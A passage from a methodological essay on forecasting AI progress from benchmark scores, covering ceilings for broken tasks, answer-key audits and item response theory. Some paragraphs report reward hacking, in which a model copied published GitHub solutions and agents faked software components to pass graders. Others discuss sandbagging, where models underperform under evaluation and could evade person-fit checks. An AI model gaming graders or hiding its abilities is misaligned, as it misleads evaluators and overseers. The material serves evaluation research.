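*BRIDGE* (2026) provides a realistic set of weights. On the software tasks that METR uses for its time horizons, each extra unit of estimated difficulty went with about 2.26 times as much human time. With that ratio, the hardest items in the even-spread example count about 680 times as much as the easiest. The five models score about 10, 33, 72, 94 and 99 percent instead of 50, 73, 91, 98 and 99.8. This weighting leaves more room for improvement in the middle of the record, but the suite still saturates. The scores are also noisier, because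 a 50-item suite weighted this way is roughly as precise as 15 equally weighted items.

Weights can also change the ranking. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* describes a FrontierMath pattern that seemed to hold for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro. One model solved about 40 percent of the problems in the three easier tiers and 20 percent of those in the hardest, while the other solved 60 and 5 percent. The first scores higher overall only if the hardest tier gets more than 57 percent of the weight. When the order of two models depends on the weights, a single ability cannot fully describe them, and transforming the total score cannot fix that.

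### Plotting the difficulties first

The spread of task difficulty varies between benchmarks, so no single shape is a safe default. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) plotted how often AI agents solved each task in several suites. Some suites were concentrated towards hard tasks, while in another the easiest tasks clustered at success rates of 70 to 100 percent. A forecaster should therefore estimate the task difficulties, using methods explained in a later section, and plot them before choosing a transform.

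Nguyen and Fithian (2026) provide a good example to copy in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They estimated the difficulty of 228 METR tasks from the results of 26 models and plotted each task's difficulty against the time it takes humans. The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Tasks that seem well spread by human time can therefore be similarly difficult for AI, and a pass rate would jump as models reached that level of difficulty.

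The most useful plot for choosing a transform shows the share of items at or below each difficulty, with the models' estimated abilities marked on the same axis. If the difficulties are nearly identical, the forecaster can use log-odds. If they follow a bell curve, log-odds multiplied by a constant or the probit is suitable, and if they are evenly spread, Wright and Stone's formula is. If the plot has a gap or an odd shape, the forecaster can average the items' success curves to get S directly and read each model's ability from it. This also works for the regular shapes, so the named transforms are mainly useful when testers publish only total scores.

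The forecast depends on the part of the plot above the best model, so that part needs the closest look. Items that no model has solved are hard, but the results put no upper limit on their estimated difficulty. If only two such items remain, they could be the end of an even spread or the start of a long tail. The forecaster should then calculate the date under both assumptions and report the range.

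## Correcting for broken tasks, wrong answer keys and guessing

An item that no model has solved may be very hard, or it may be impossible. The answer key may be wrong, the question may have two reasonable readings, the task may depend on a missing file, or the grader (the program that marks the answers) may be faulty. The changelog on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a grader fault that had affected the scores of GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2, and a misprinted public problem that several models had been answering correctly as printed.

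Broken tasks and wrong answer keys lower a suite's ceiling, so even a perfect solver would score below 100 percent. Guessing sets a floor of about 25 percent on a four-option exam such as MMLU. Plain log-odds use a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100 percent, so they misplace models on any suite with different limits.

### The curve with a floor and a ceiling

The corrected curve is

p = c + (d−c)·σ(a(θ−b)),

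where c is the floor, d is the ceiling and σ(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)) is the logistic curve. As before, p is the expected pass rate, θ the model's ability and b the difficulty. The discrimination, a, sets how sharply success rises with ability. A very weak model scores c, a very strong one scores d, and a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores halfway between them. Solving for ability gives

a(θ−b) = ln[(p−c)/(d−p)],

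which is the ordinary log-odds when c is 0 and d is 1. Ho and colleagues mention both limits in a footnote, but the main curve they fit runs from 0 to 100 percent.

Suppose 2 of the 50 hacking tasks in the earlier example are unsolvable and guessing never works, so d is 0.96. A model that solves 44 tasks has failed only four solvable ones, so its log-odds are ln(44/4) = 2.40 instead of ln(44/6) = 1.99. For a score of 47, the log-odds rise from 2.75 to 3.85. For a score of 48, they rise from 3.18 to infinity, because the model has solved every solvable task. The correction nearly doubles the gap in log-odds between scores of 44 and 47, from 0.76 to 1.45. It also raises the standard error at 47 from 0.60 to 1.01, because that estimate now depends on a single failed task.

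Imperfect marking leads to the same formula. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) considers a marker who passes a share s of correct answers and a share α of incorrect ones. If a model's answers are correct with probability q, its observed pass rate is α + (s−α)q, so α is the floor and s is the ceiling. A suite can therefore have a floor even if guesses are almost never correct. To recover q, the forecaster needs estimates of s and α that are independent of the score.

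The guessing floor matters most for weak models. Ignoring a floor of 25 percent adds 0.84 to the log-odds at a pass rate of 44 percent, but only 0.33 at 90 percent. This makes early models look too able and the trend look too flat. The correction is approximate, because a model that can rule out two of four options will guess right half the time. Suites with open answers mostly avoid the problem. FrontierMath answers, for example, are typically large integers or complicated symbolic numbers (Epoch AI, *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 2025), so lucky guesses are very rare.

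### Small errors in the ceiling bend the trend

Near saturation, the ceiling matters much more than the floor. Suppose 4 percent of the tasks in a large suite are unsolvable, and the true log-odds of six successive models on the solvable tasks rise by exactly 1 from each model to the next.

| True log-odds | Pass rate (%) | Log-odds, ceiling ignored | Log-odds, ceiling set at 95 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
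| 0.5 | 59.8 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 | 78.5 | 1.29 | 1.56 |
| 2.5 | 88.7 | 2.06 | 2.65 |
| 3.5 | 93.2 | 2.62 | 3.94 |
| 4.5 | 94.9 | 2.93 | 7.46 |
| 5.5 | 95.6 | 3.08 | undefined |

Ignoring the ceiling makes steady progress seem to stall, with a last step of only 0.15. If the forecaster instead sets the ceiling one percentage point too low, progress seems to surge, with a step of 3.52 to the fifth model. The sixth model then scores above the assumed ceiling, which reveals the mistake, but too late for anyone who made the forecast after the fifth model.

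MMLU scores are just as sensitive. The gain from GPT-4 (86.4 percent) to GPT-4.1 (90.2 percent) is 0.37 in plain log-odds. Correcting for the exam's guessing floor and a ceiling of roughly 93 percent raises it to 0.92. Lowering the assumed ceiling by two points, to 91 percent, nearly doubles the apparent gain again, to 1.81.

### Re-marking the items that strong models fail

As models improve, broken items make up a growing share of their failures. If 4 percent of items are unsolvable, they account for a third of the failures of a model scoring 88 percent and two thirds for a model scoring 94 percent. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) measures ability only on items that at least one of three top models got wrong. These items still separate models, but they are also the most likely to be broken, so a clean answer key matters even more. The study took its questions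 from Humanity's Last Exam, a suite of very hard academic questions, from a subset that experts had verified.

The easiest way to estimate a ceiling is to have experts recheck the items that strong models fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports such an audit. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real program and then pass tests it cannot see. Three experts had vetted every task before release. For the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of these tasks. The most common fault was a test that required a particular implementation detail, such as a function name the task never mentioned. Other tests checked for features the description left out.

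This amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4 percent of the suite, which suggests a ceiling of 83.6 percent. With that ceiling, the log-odds of the best score at the time, 80.9 percent, would be 3.40 instead of 1.44. But some faulty tasks were solvable, since GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. OpenAI took this as a sign that the model had seen related material in training. In one case, the tests required a parameter that the task did not mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its reasoning from a program's release notes. The ceiling was therefore higher for models that could recall the source material, and a corrected score of 3.40 would probably be far too high.

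The share of broken tasks can also overstate the effect on the ceiling because some defects make tasks easier. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher then judged 200 tasks (27.4 percent) broken, while a panel of five engineers per task put the number at 249 (34.1 percent). Yet the best models had scored 80.3 percent, well above the 70 percent that a 30 percent error rate seems to allow. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete fixes could pass, and such tests should not lower the estimated ceiling.

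Repairing faulty tasks is more informative than counting them. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking flagged tasks from the same suite. The engineers corrected instructions but did not change tests to fit them. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its solution, then had to solve each corrected task from the text alone. The project repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, although many of the repairs only concerned grading files. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4 percent of the 642 remaining tasks, and at least one system solved each of them. The researchers examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that no tested configuration had solved in the old version. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Many earlier failures therefore reflected faults in the suite rather than limits of the models,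 and the corrected suite is saturated.

### When strong models agree against the key

If several strong models independently give the same answer and the key has a different one, the key may be wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams and flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly. A manual check found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The other flagged questions were difficult, relied on images or referred to other questions, so a flag alone did not show that a key was wrong.

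Agreement among models is stronger evidence of a wrong answer key for some kinds of answer than for others. Models are unlikely to arrive at the same long number by chance, but they can easily pick the same one of four options. Models trained on similar text may also share a misconception. If the forecaster simply changes the key to match the models, their errors will be scored as correct.

Humanity's Last Exam shows how wrong answer keys can accumulate in a suite built to be hard. The organisers tested each question on leading models before submission and rejected it if the models answered correctly (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). A question with a wrong key passes this filter easily, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Human reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but they spent only a few minutes on each question, according to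 The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The research company FutureHouse estimated that about 29 percent of the biology and chemistry questions had incorrect or misleading answers.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then checked all 2,500 questions. Subject experts judged each question and answer, several models made eight attempts at each question, and internal reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. These figures do not give an error rate, because some revisions only corrected the worked explanation, which does not affect scores.

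GPT-5.2 scored 33.4 percent on the original text-only questions and 43.3 percent after the revision. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, its score rose from 14.4 to 52.5 percent. Weaker models tended to gain more. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 points and Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.8, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.72 to 0.49 in log-odds. Correcting a suite can therefore change the slope of a trend as well as its level. The gains may be somewhat too large, because reviewers found errors partly through model answers that disagreed with the key, and a wrong answer that happened to match the key would not have alerted them.

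### Fitting the ceiling to the scores

Without an audit, a forecaster can estimate d by finding the value that best fits the scores. This works reasonably well if many models have reached the flat part of the curve and other suites show that their ability is still rising. It works badly on a single saturated suite, because a lower d with a higher ability can give the same score. For example, log-odds of 2.75 with a ceiling of 100 percent, 3.85 with a ceiling of 96 percent and 4.54 with a ceiling of 95 percent all give a score of 94 percent.

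Results on individual items partly show why strong models fail. If the models fail different items each time, the failures are probably due to chance. If they all fail the same few items on every attempt, those items are either broken or too hard for all of them, and the results alone cannot show which.

Epoch AI faced this problem with FrontierMath in October 2025, when it pooled more than 100 runs by various models and found that 57 percent of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 had been solved at least once. Doubling GPT-5's attempts from one to two added 5.4 percentage points to the share solved, but doubling them from 16 to 32 added only 1.5. Epoch AI guessed that those models would solve less than 70 percent even with unlimited attempts. It allowed for errors in up to 10 percent of the problems and concluded that another 20 percent were probably too difficult for the models.

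The allowance for errors was much too small. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, after human review, Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). This left about 57 percent of the original 300 problems unchanged, almost exactly the share that models had solved in 2025. The match may be a coincidence, since models can solve some faulty problems and fail sound ones. Even so, errors may account for much of the benchmark's apparent difficulty.

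The ceiling cannot be lower than the share of items that at least one model has genuinely solved. GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench therefore means the ceiling there is 100 percent, provided all its passes were genuine.

An audit that finds no errors still leaves some uncertainty about the ceiling. For *VeRA* (2026), which generates new versions of mathematics questions, experts checked 209 generated questions and found no errors. The true error rate could still be as high as 1.4 percent at 95 percent confidence (1−0.05^(1/n), with n = 209). Many of the questions shared templates, and counting each template once raises that limit to 2.0 percent. A score of 98 percent corresponds to log-odds of 5.10 if the ceiling is 98.6 percent, but 3.89 if it is 100 percent. It is better to run the forecast with a range of ceilings than to choose one.

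### Wrong passes and reward hacking

Auditing only failures biases the corrected score upwards, because it can remove failures from the count but can't find passes that should have been failures. In the 50-task example, checking the six failures of the model that solved 44 tasks reveals two unsolvable tasks and raises its log-odds from 1.99 to 2.40. If a check of the 44 passes had also shown that four were wrong, the model would have solved 40 of 48 solvable tasks, and its log-odds would be 1.61, below the uncorrected value.

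Wrong passes seem to be common in coding suites. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected about 20 percent of the solutions that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 changed rank. OpenAI's audit of the same suite covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could not have measured how common wrong passes are.

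*Veritas* (2026) tests graders by giving them flawed answers. In DeepSWE, a coding suite, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to the reference solution even with one piece removed. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, the graders for only 6 of 66 tasks accepted a corrupted result. These counts don't measure how often models submit such work. In a third suite, MCP-Atlas, the grader is an AI model, which can wrongly pass or wrongly fail an answer. It changed its verdict on identical input for 72 of 500 tasks.

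A model can also pass the grader without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Dan and colleagues report that a frontier model copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 SWE-Bench Pro tasks that it was credited with solving. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model still passed 237 of those tasks. The other 114 had accounted for 15.6 percentage points of its score. Some agents that could not download a software component made a fake one that worked only on the machine they were using. The researchers now cut off network access during the attempt and grade each solution on a clean machine.

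Like guessing, reward hacking raises scores, but subtracting a constant floor does not correct for it. Blind guessing helps every model equally, while better models are probably better at finding shortcuts. If so, false passes become more common over time and make the trend too steep. Counting every hacked pass as a failure overcorrects, since the model in the GitHub case solved about two thirds of those tasks without the shortcut. Rerunning the model with the shortcut blocked is more accurate.

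The best protection is to audit the whole suite, passes included. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) did this for 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a collection used for training. AI agents looked for tests that were too strict or too lenient, and had to reproduce every suspected error by running code. To show that a test was too strict, for example, an agent had to write a valid fix that the test rejected. The audit found overly strict tests in 1,091 tasks, or 48 percent, and agents based on two different developers' models agreed on 963 of them. A forecaster who can't check everything can check random samples of the passes and the failures and use them to estimate s and α.

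Two easy checks can come first. An empty submission should fail every task, and each task's reference solution should pass. SWE-Bench Pro V2 meets both conditions. A task that passes the second check may still be unfair, because a test written around the reference solution may reject every other correct one.

### Rescoring the earlier models

A repaired suite is in effect a new suite, because clearer instructions make some tasks easier and removing tasks changes the spread of difficulty. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored a record 50 percent on Tiers 1–3 of the uncorrected benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87 percent on the corrected version, and that scores rose across the board while rankings stayed similar. A trend line through both results would count the effect of the repair as progress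 in AI.

If results for individual items exist, the forecaster can drop every item known to be broken, including those that some models passed, and recalculate all the models' scores on the rest. If an item's wording has been corrected, the older models must be run on it again. A wrong key is easier to fix, because the forecaster can re-mark the saved answers. Faults in very easy tasks are also worth correcting, since unexpected failures on those tasks can distort a time horizon. If only total scores survive, the best the forecaster can do is apply the same range of ceilings to every model and see how much the predicted date changes.

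## Estimating ability from individual task results

A total score shows how many items a model solved but not which ones. Item response theory (IRT) uses each model's result on each item to estimate the models' abilities and the items' difficulties together. The forecaster no longer has to guess how the difficulties are distributed, but still has to assume a shape for the curve that relates ability to the chance of solving an item.

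### Inferring ability and difficulty together

IRT starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell for success or failure. Many benchmarks have no public table of this kind, so Ho and colleagues built their scale from whole-benchmark averages. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should have to publish these tables.

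The simplest success curve is the one-parameter, or Rasch, curve, P = σ(θ−b), where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and σ is the logistic function. It is equally steep for every item. Suppose four models each attempt five items once.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Solved | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.94 |
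| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −0.61 |
| Model C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.94 |
| Solvers | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | | |
| Difficulty | −1.57 | −1.57 | 0 | 1.57 | 1.57 | | |

We estimate the abilities and difficulties in the table by repeated adjustment. Our first guess at each model's ability is the log-odds of its total score, which gives −1.39, −0.41, 0.41 and 1.39 for the four models. Holding these fixed, we choose each item's difficulty so that the expected number of solvers equals the actual number. This gives −1.35 for items 1 and 2 and 1.35 for items 4 and 5. We then hold the difficulties fixed and choose each ability so that the model's expected score equals its actual score, which moves model D from 1.39 to 1.80. We repeat the two steps until the values stop changing, and the table shows the result. Model D's predicted chances of success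 are then 97 percent on items 1 and 2, 87 percent on item 3 and 59 percent on items 4 and 5, which add up to its score of 4.

Five items are far too few to estimate ability precisely. Even if we treat the item difficulties as known, the estimate of model D's ability has a standard error of 1.24, so we cannot tell whether model D is better than model C.

Real tables often have gaps. IRT can handle them because the curve accounts for difficulty. A model that attempted only the harder half of a suite can therefore share a scale with one that attempted only the easier half. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) relied on this in its *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). It tested the model on some of the 285 challenges in a hacking suite and estimated a score of 32 percent for the whole suite. But the Stanford AIMS Lab points out that the reason for a gap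 matters. If testers skip the items they expect a model to fail, for example, the gaps carry information that the standard calculation ignores.

The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 10 to every θ and every b would leave every prediction the same. The analyst therefore has to choose where to put zero. The example sets the average difficulty at 0, while Zhang and colleagues put the May 2024 version of GPT-4o at 0. On the Rasch scale, each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on any item by e, about 2.7. CAISI rescales ability so that 400 additional points multiply the odds by ten. It placed GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given item should be about 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

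### When equal accuracy means unequal ability

Under the Rasch curve, a model's ability estimate depends only on how many items it solves, so any two models that solve three of the five items get the same estimate. The two-parameter curve, P = σ(a(θ−b)), adds a discrimination parameter, a, for each item, which lets the probability of success rise more sharply with ability on some items than on others.

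Suppose item 4 has a discrimination of 2, item 5 has 0.5 and the rest have 1, with the difficulties unchanged. One model solves items 1, 2 and 4, and another solves items 1, 2 and 5. Both have an accuracy of 60 percent and a Rasch ability of 0.61. The two-parameter curve gives the first model an ability of 1.57 and the second 0.14. Weak models rarely solve item 4, so solving it is strong evidence of ability, while success on item 5 depends much more on chance.

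In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2026) tested seven open models on eight language and reasoning tasks. One model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, but a higher IRT ability estimate on the word-category task because that task had harder questions. Jo and Wilson do not claim that either measure is the correct one. Unlike IRT, accuracy assumes that every question is equally informative, and evaluators should state whether they make that assumption. A forecaster who switches from one measure to the other may get a different trend from the same results.

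Researchers disagree about whether to estimate discriminations at all. CAISI uses the Rasch curve because it is simple and predicts results well. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) favour estimating discriminations in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the largest study of its kind. They ran 192 models on eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items, counting the behaviour each benchmark rewards, often a refusal, as correct. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and a standard statistical test rejected equal discriminations on all eight. A stricter criterion that penalises extra parameters favoured the Rasch curve on seven of them, which the researchers attribute to the size of the penalty.

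Items clearly differ in discrimination, but 192 models is a small sample for estimating by how much. If an item happens to separate the stronger models from the weaker ones perfectly, its best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other half, these items kept only 28 percent of that discrimination on one benchmark and 38 percent on another. Adding a mild assumption that extreme values are unlikely raised these figures to 68 and 76 percent.

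Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, found similar problems in simulations covering 18,000 conditions. Estimation methods designed for human exams could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could handle that size but could rank models unreliably when there were few models or their abilities were close together. A forecaster may have only a dozen frontier models, so it is sensible to fit both curves and check whether the trend holds with each.

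### Perfect scores and unsolved items

Suppose a fifth model solves all five items in the example. Its estimated ability is infinite, like the log-odds of a perfect score, so the results set only a lower bound on its ability, which is 0.72 at 95 percent confidence. That bound is below the estimate of 1.94 for model D, which failed an item, so the perfect score does not show that the new model is the best so far.

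Analysts often get a finite estimate by assuming in advance that abilities follow a normal distribution. If that distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the fifth model's estimated ability is 1.39. If the standard deviation is 2, the estimate is 2.57. The task results are the same in both cases, so the difference of 1.18 comes entirely from the assumed standard deviation. A distribution centred on past models' abilities also pulls the newest model's estimate towards them, which can make progress seem to slow just as the suite saturates.

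If no model has solved an item, its difficulty also has only a lower bound. For example, if all four original models fail a sixth item, the bound is 0.37 at the same confidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues dropped items on which every model got the same result, which is harmless when comparing those models. The unsolved items are worth keeping for forecasting, because the next model may solve them.

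### Item information and the best models

Fisher information measures how much an item can tell us about a model's ability. For the two-parameter curve it is

I = a²P(1−P),

and the information from separate items adds up. The standard error of ability is about 1/√(total information). P(1−P) is largest when P is 50 percent, because then the result is hardest to predict. The table shows how many items with a discrimination of 1 it takes to bring the standard error down to 0.2.

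| Chance of success on each item | Information per item | Items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.250 | 100 |
| 80 percent | 0.160 | 157 |
| 90 percent | 0.090 | 278 |
| 96 percent | 0.038 | 652 |
| 99 percent | 0.010 | 2,526 |

An item with a discrimination of 2 provides as much information at its best point as four items with a discrimination of 1, but over a narrower range of ability.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows that some benchmark suites are more informative than others. The five models it compares scored between 95 and 100 percent on all three mathematics suites, so those suites provide little information about which is best. On two hacking suites, the highest scores were 57 and 71 percent, near the most informative range. CAISI also fits a separate scale to the hacking results, which is the better basis for forecasting when models will reach a hacking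 threshold, because progress in other fields can raise a model's score on the overall scale.

Even when its tasks are suitably difficult, a small suite produces ability estimates with wide intervals. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* estimated hacking ability from 117 challenges. It placed GLM-5.1 at 2.12 and its successor GLM-5.2 at 1.73, with 95 percent intervals of about ±0.4, so the apparent decline may be due to chance.

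A forecaster needs hard items before the models that will solve them arrive, but also needs some successes to estimate how hard those items are. Repeated attempts can produce those successes if the items are not too far beyond current models. If an item's difficulty is two units above the ability of today's best model, that model should solve it 12 percent of the time, and ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 72 percent of the time. If the difficulty is four units above, the success rate is 1.8 percent and ten attempts will usually all fail.

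Adaptive testing shortens a test by updating the model's estimated ability after each answer and then choosing the item that provides the most information at that level. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items predicted a model's full score on three of their benchmarks with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random items. These short tests used 97 to 99 percent fewer items. The advantage shrank as tests got longer, and with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

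*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) collected the results of 65 models on 109,564 items. Its method, which estimates several abilities at once, predicted scores on 112 unseen tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points after 16 items. When the method also accounted for how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) each item uses, it reached that accuracy with 22,000 tokens instead of 141,000.

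These savings make frequent testing practical, but an error of 7 percentage points is as large as the gap between scores of 92 and 99 percent. An adaptive test also cannot select an item that the newest model has a 50 percent chance of solving if the suite contains no such items.

### What passed items can still reveal

Two models can solve the same item in very different ways. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests whether transcripts, the full records of how models worked, can separate models whose scores no longer do. The researchers grouped models by the half-year of their release. They treated an item as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it, and used IRT on the remaining items to measure the new models' abilities. An AI judge then read pairs of correct transcripts from the saturated items and judged which came from the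 more capable model.

Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, these judgments predicted ability with a mean squared error of 0.26, or a typical error of about half a unit. The comparison method, which ignored transcripts, had an error of 1.37, about 5.3 times as large. In hacking tasks, hiding the models' commands and the results of those commands raised the error from 0.20 to 0.79, so they seem to contain much of the evidence about ability. The judge was also more accurate than the comparison method for six closed models on coding tasks, even though the models' reasoning was hidden.

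However, the comparison method was easy to beat because it gave every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models, as if progress had stopped. A forecaster would at least extend the existing trend, so the useful test is whether transcripts improve on that. The judge also failed when a forecaster would have needed it most, in early 2025, when developers released the first open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It underestimated the mathematical ability of the five in the study by 2.1 to 3.0 units.

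### Linking an old suite to a new one

When a suite saturates, testers usually move to a harder one. The two suites can share a scale only if some models were tested on both or some items appear in both. Without this overlap, we can't tell whether a model at 2 on the new scale is better than a model at 3 on the old one. In Zhang and colleagues' data, GPT-4o has scores on 17 benchmarks from 2024 to 2026, which helps place those benchmarks on a common scale. CAISI keeps results from older suites such as Cybench in its fit for the same reason.

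With the Rasch curve, the link is a single number, the average difference between the common models' abilities on the two scales. Its precision depends on those models' scores. Suppose five models take two suites, each with 50 equally difficult items. If each model solves half of each suite, the link has a standard error of 0.18. If each solves 48 items of the old suite and 2 of the new one, the standard error is 0.46. The second case is common because testers build a new suite when the best models have nearly finished the old one.

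Errors build up along a chain of suites. After four links, the standard errors in the example double, to 0.36 and 0.91. If ability rises by one unit a year, 0.91 is almost 11 months of progress. An error in a link shifts every model after it by the same amount, so it looks like a sudden jump or stall on a chart, and the scatter of points around the trend line doesn't reveal it. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) accounts for this error by repeating the link for many plausible sets of item parameters and including the resulting spread in the final estimates.

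The unit can also change from one suite to the next, and these errors multiply when several suites are linked in sequence. Costa compared seven AI systems on two versions of METR's time-horizon suite. Each doubling on the old version corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95 percent interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If three successive links each stretched the scale by 20 percent, progress would look 73 percent faster. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 percent stretch would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions, several times the six or seven available.

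Testing AI has one advantage over testing people, because an old model can take a new test without having learned anything since the last one. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) divides large benchmarks into parts and links them through models that answered every part, which is rarely feasible with human examinees. A forecaster should likewise run older models on each new suite while developers still offer those models, and choose ones that span the range of scores.

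Linking scales through common items carries a different risk, because new models may have trained on those items. If they have, the shared items will look easier relative to the rest of the new suite, and aligning the scales on them will push the whole new scale upwards. If training lowers the apparent difficulty of every shared item by one unit, the new models' ability estimates will be one unit too high.

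### Assumptions that AI models break

IRT assumes that results are independent of one another once a model's ability and an item's difficulty are accounted for. Related models violate this assumption. Suppose the developer of model C in the first example releases a near-copy that gets the same five results. Items 1 and 3 are now each solved by three of the five models, so the Rasch fit gives them equal difficulty. Without the copy, item 1 was 1.57 units easier. Of the 192 models in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Counting each related model as a separate test-taker can distort the difficulty estimates and make them look more certain than they are. A forecaster can refit the scale with one model per family to see how much the estimates change.

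Models also make systematic errors. Jo and Wilson note that small changes in wording or format can change a model's answers, yet most benchmarks phrase each question only one way. They suggest testing several phrasings and treating them as a cluster. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch curve by placing models and items on a map, where a model is more likely to succeed on items closer to it. Clusters on the map can reveal items that favour particular models.

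Training on test items makes them easier only for the models that saw them, so no single difficulty value is right for all models. Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's ability also varied with the choice of benchmarks. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, the model seemed about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which includes unpublished tasks, it was level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. Exposure to public items and DeepSeek's selection of benchmarks may each explain part of the gap.

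IRT also assumes that test-takers do their best. A person-fit statistic can flag improbable patterns of results, such as a model failing easy items while solving hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this statistic by telling models that they were under evaluation and should behave as cautiously as possible. When the models changed their behaviour on only some items, the statistic detected 80 to 100 percent of cases. When they changed it on every item, it detected only 18 to 20 percent with two of the three prompts and 70 percent with the third. Comparing a model's estimated ability with an earlier estimate detected 84 percent of these uniform changes, but a newly released model has no earlier estimate. A new model that hid its hacking skill evenly across a suite could therefore receive too low an ability estimate.

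New training methods can change which items are hard. If long reasoning helps much more with mathematics than with factual recall, a scale fitted to older models will have the wrong order of difficulties for newer ones. To check for this, a forecaster can estimate the difficulties separately for models from before and after the change, then plot one set against the other. Items that have kept their relative difficulty will lie close to a straight line, and those far from it should not be used to link the two generations. If many items are far from the line, it is safer to fit the trend to the newer generation alone. CAISI starts its trend lines at OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to support reasoning, although this leaves fewer models for checking whether the trend is straight.

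## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

Ho and colleagues treat each benchmark as a single item, so they don't need results for individual items. This loses the detail within each benchmark, but it lets them use far more published results and so compare models released years apart.

### Fitting the scale

Their curve is

score = σ(α(C−D)),

where σ is the logistic function. C is the model's ability, and D is the benchmark's difficulty, meaning the ability at which a model should score 50 percent. The slope, α, is steep if the benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because models then go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a narrow range of ability. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the slope is shallow.

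The curve makes the log-odds of a score equal to α(C−D), so each extra unit of ability adds the same amount to a model's log-odds on a given benchmark, whether the model is weak or strong. The claim that steps on the scale are equal depends on this assumption. The assumption is only approximately true for a suite with evenly spread items, and a clipped straight line fits the data about as well.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The average model had scores on only about seven benchmarks, so about 80 percent of the possible scores were missing. The scale depends on models that share benchmarks, so the researchers dropped any model with fewer than four scores. Epoch AI had run some of the tests itself with a consistent setup. The other scores came from outside sources, which often gave different models different prompts and tools. When a model had several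 scores on one benchmark, the researchers kept the highest.

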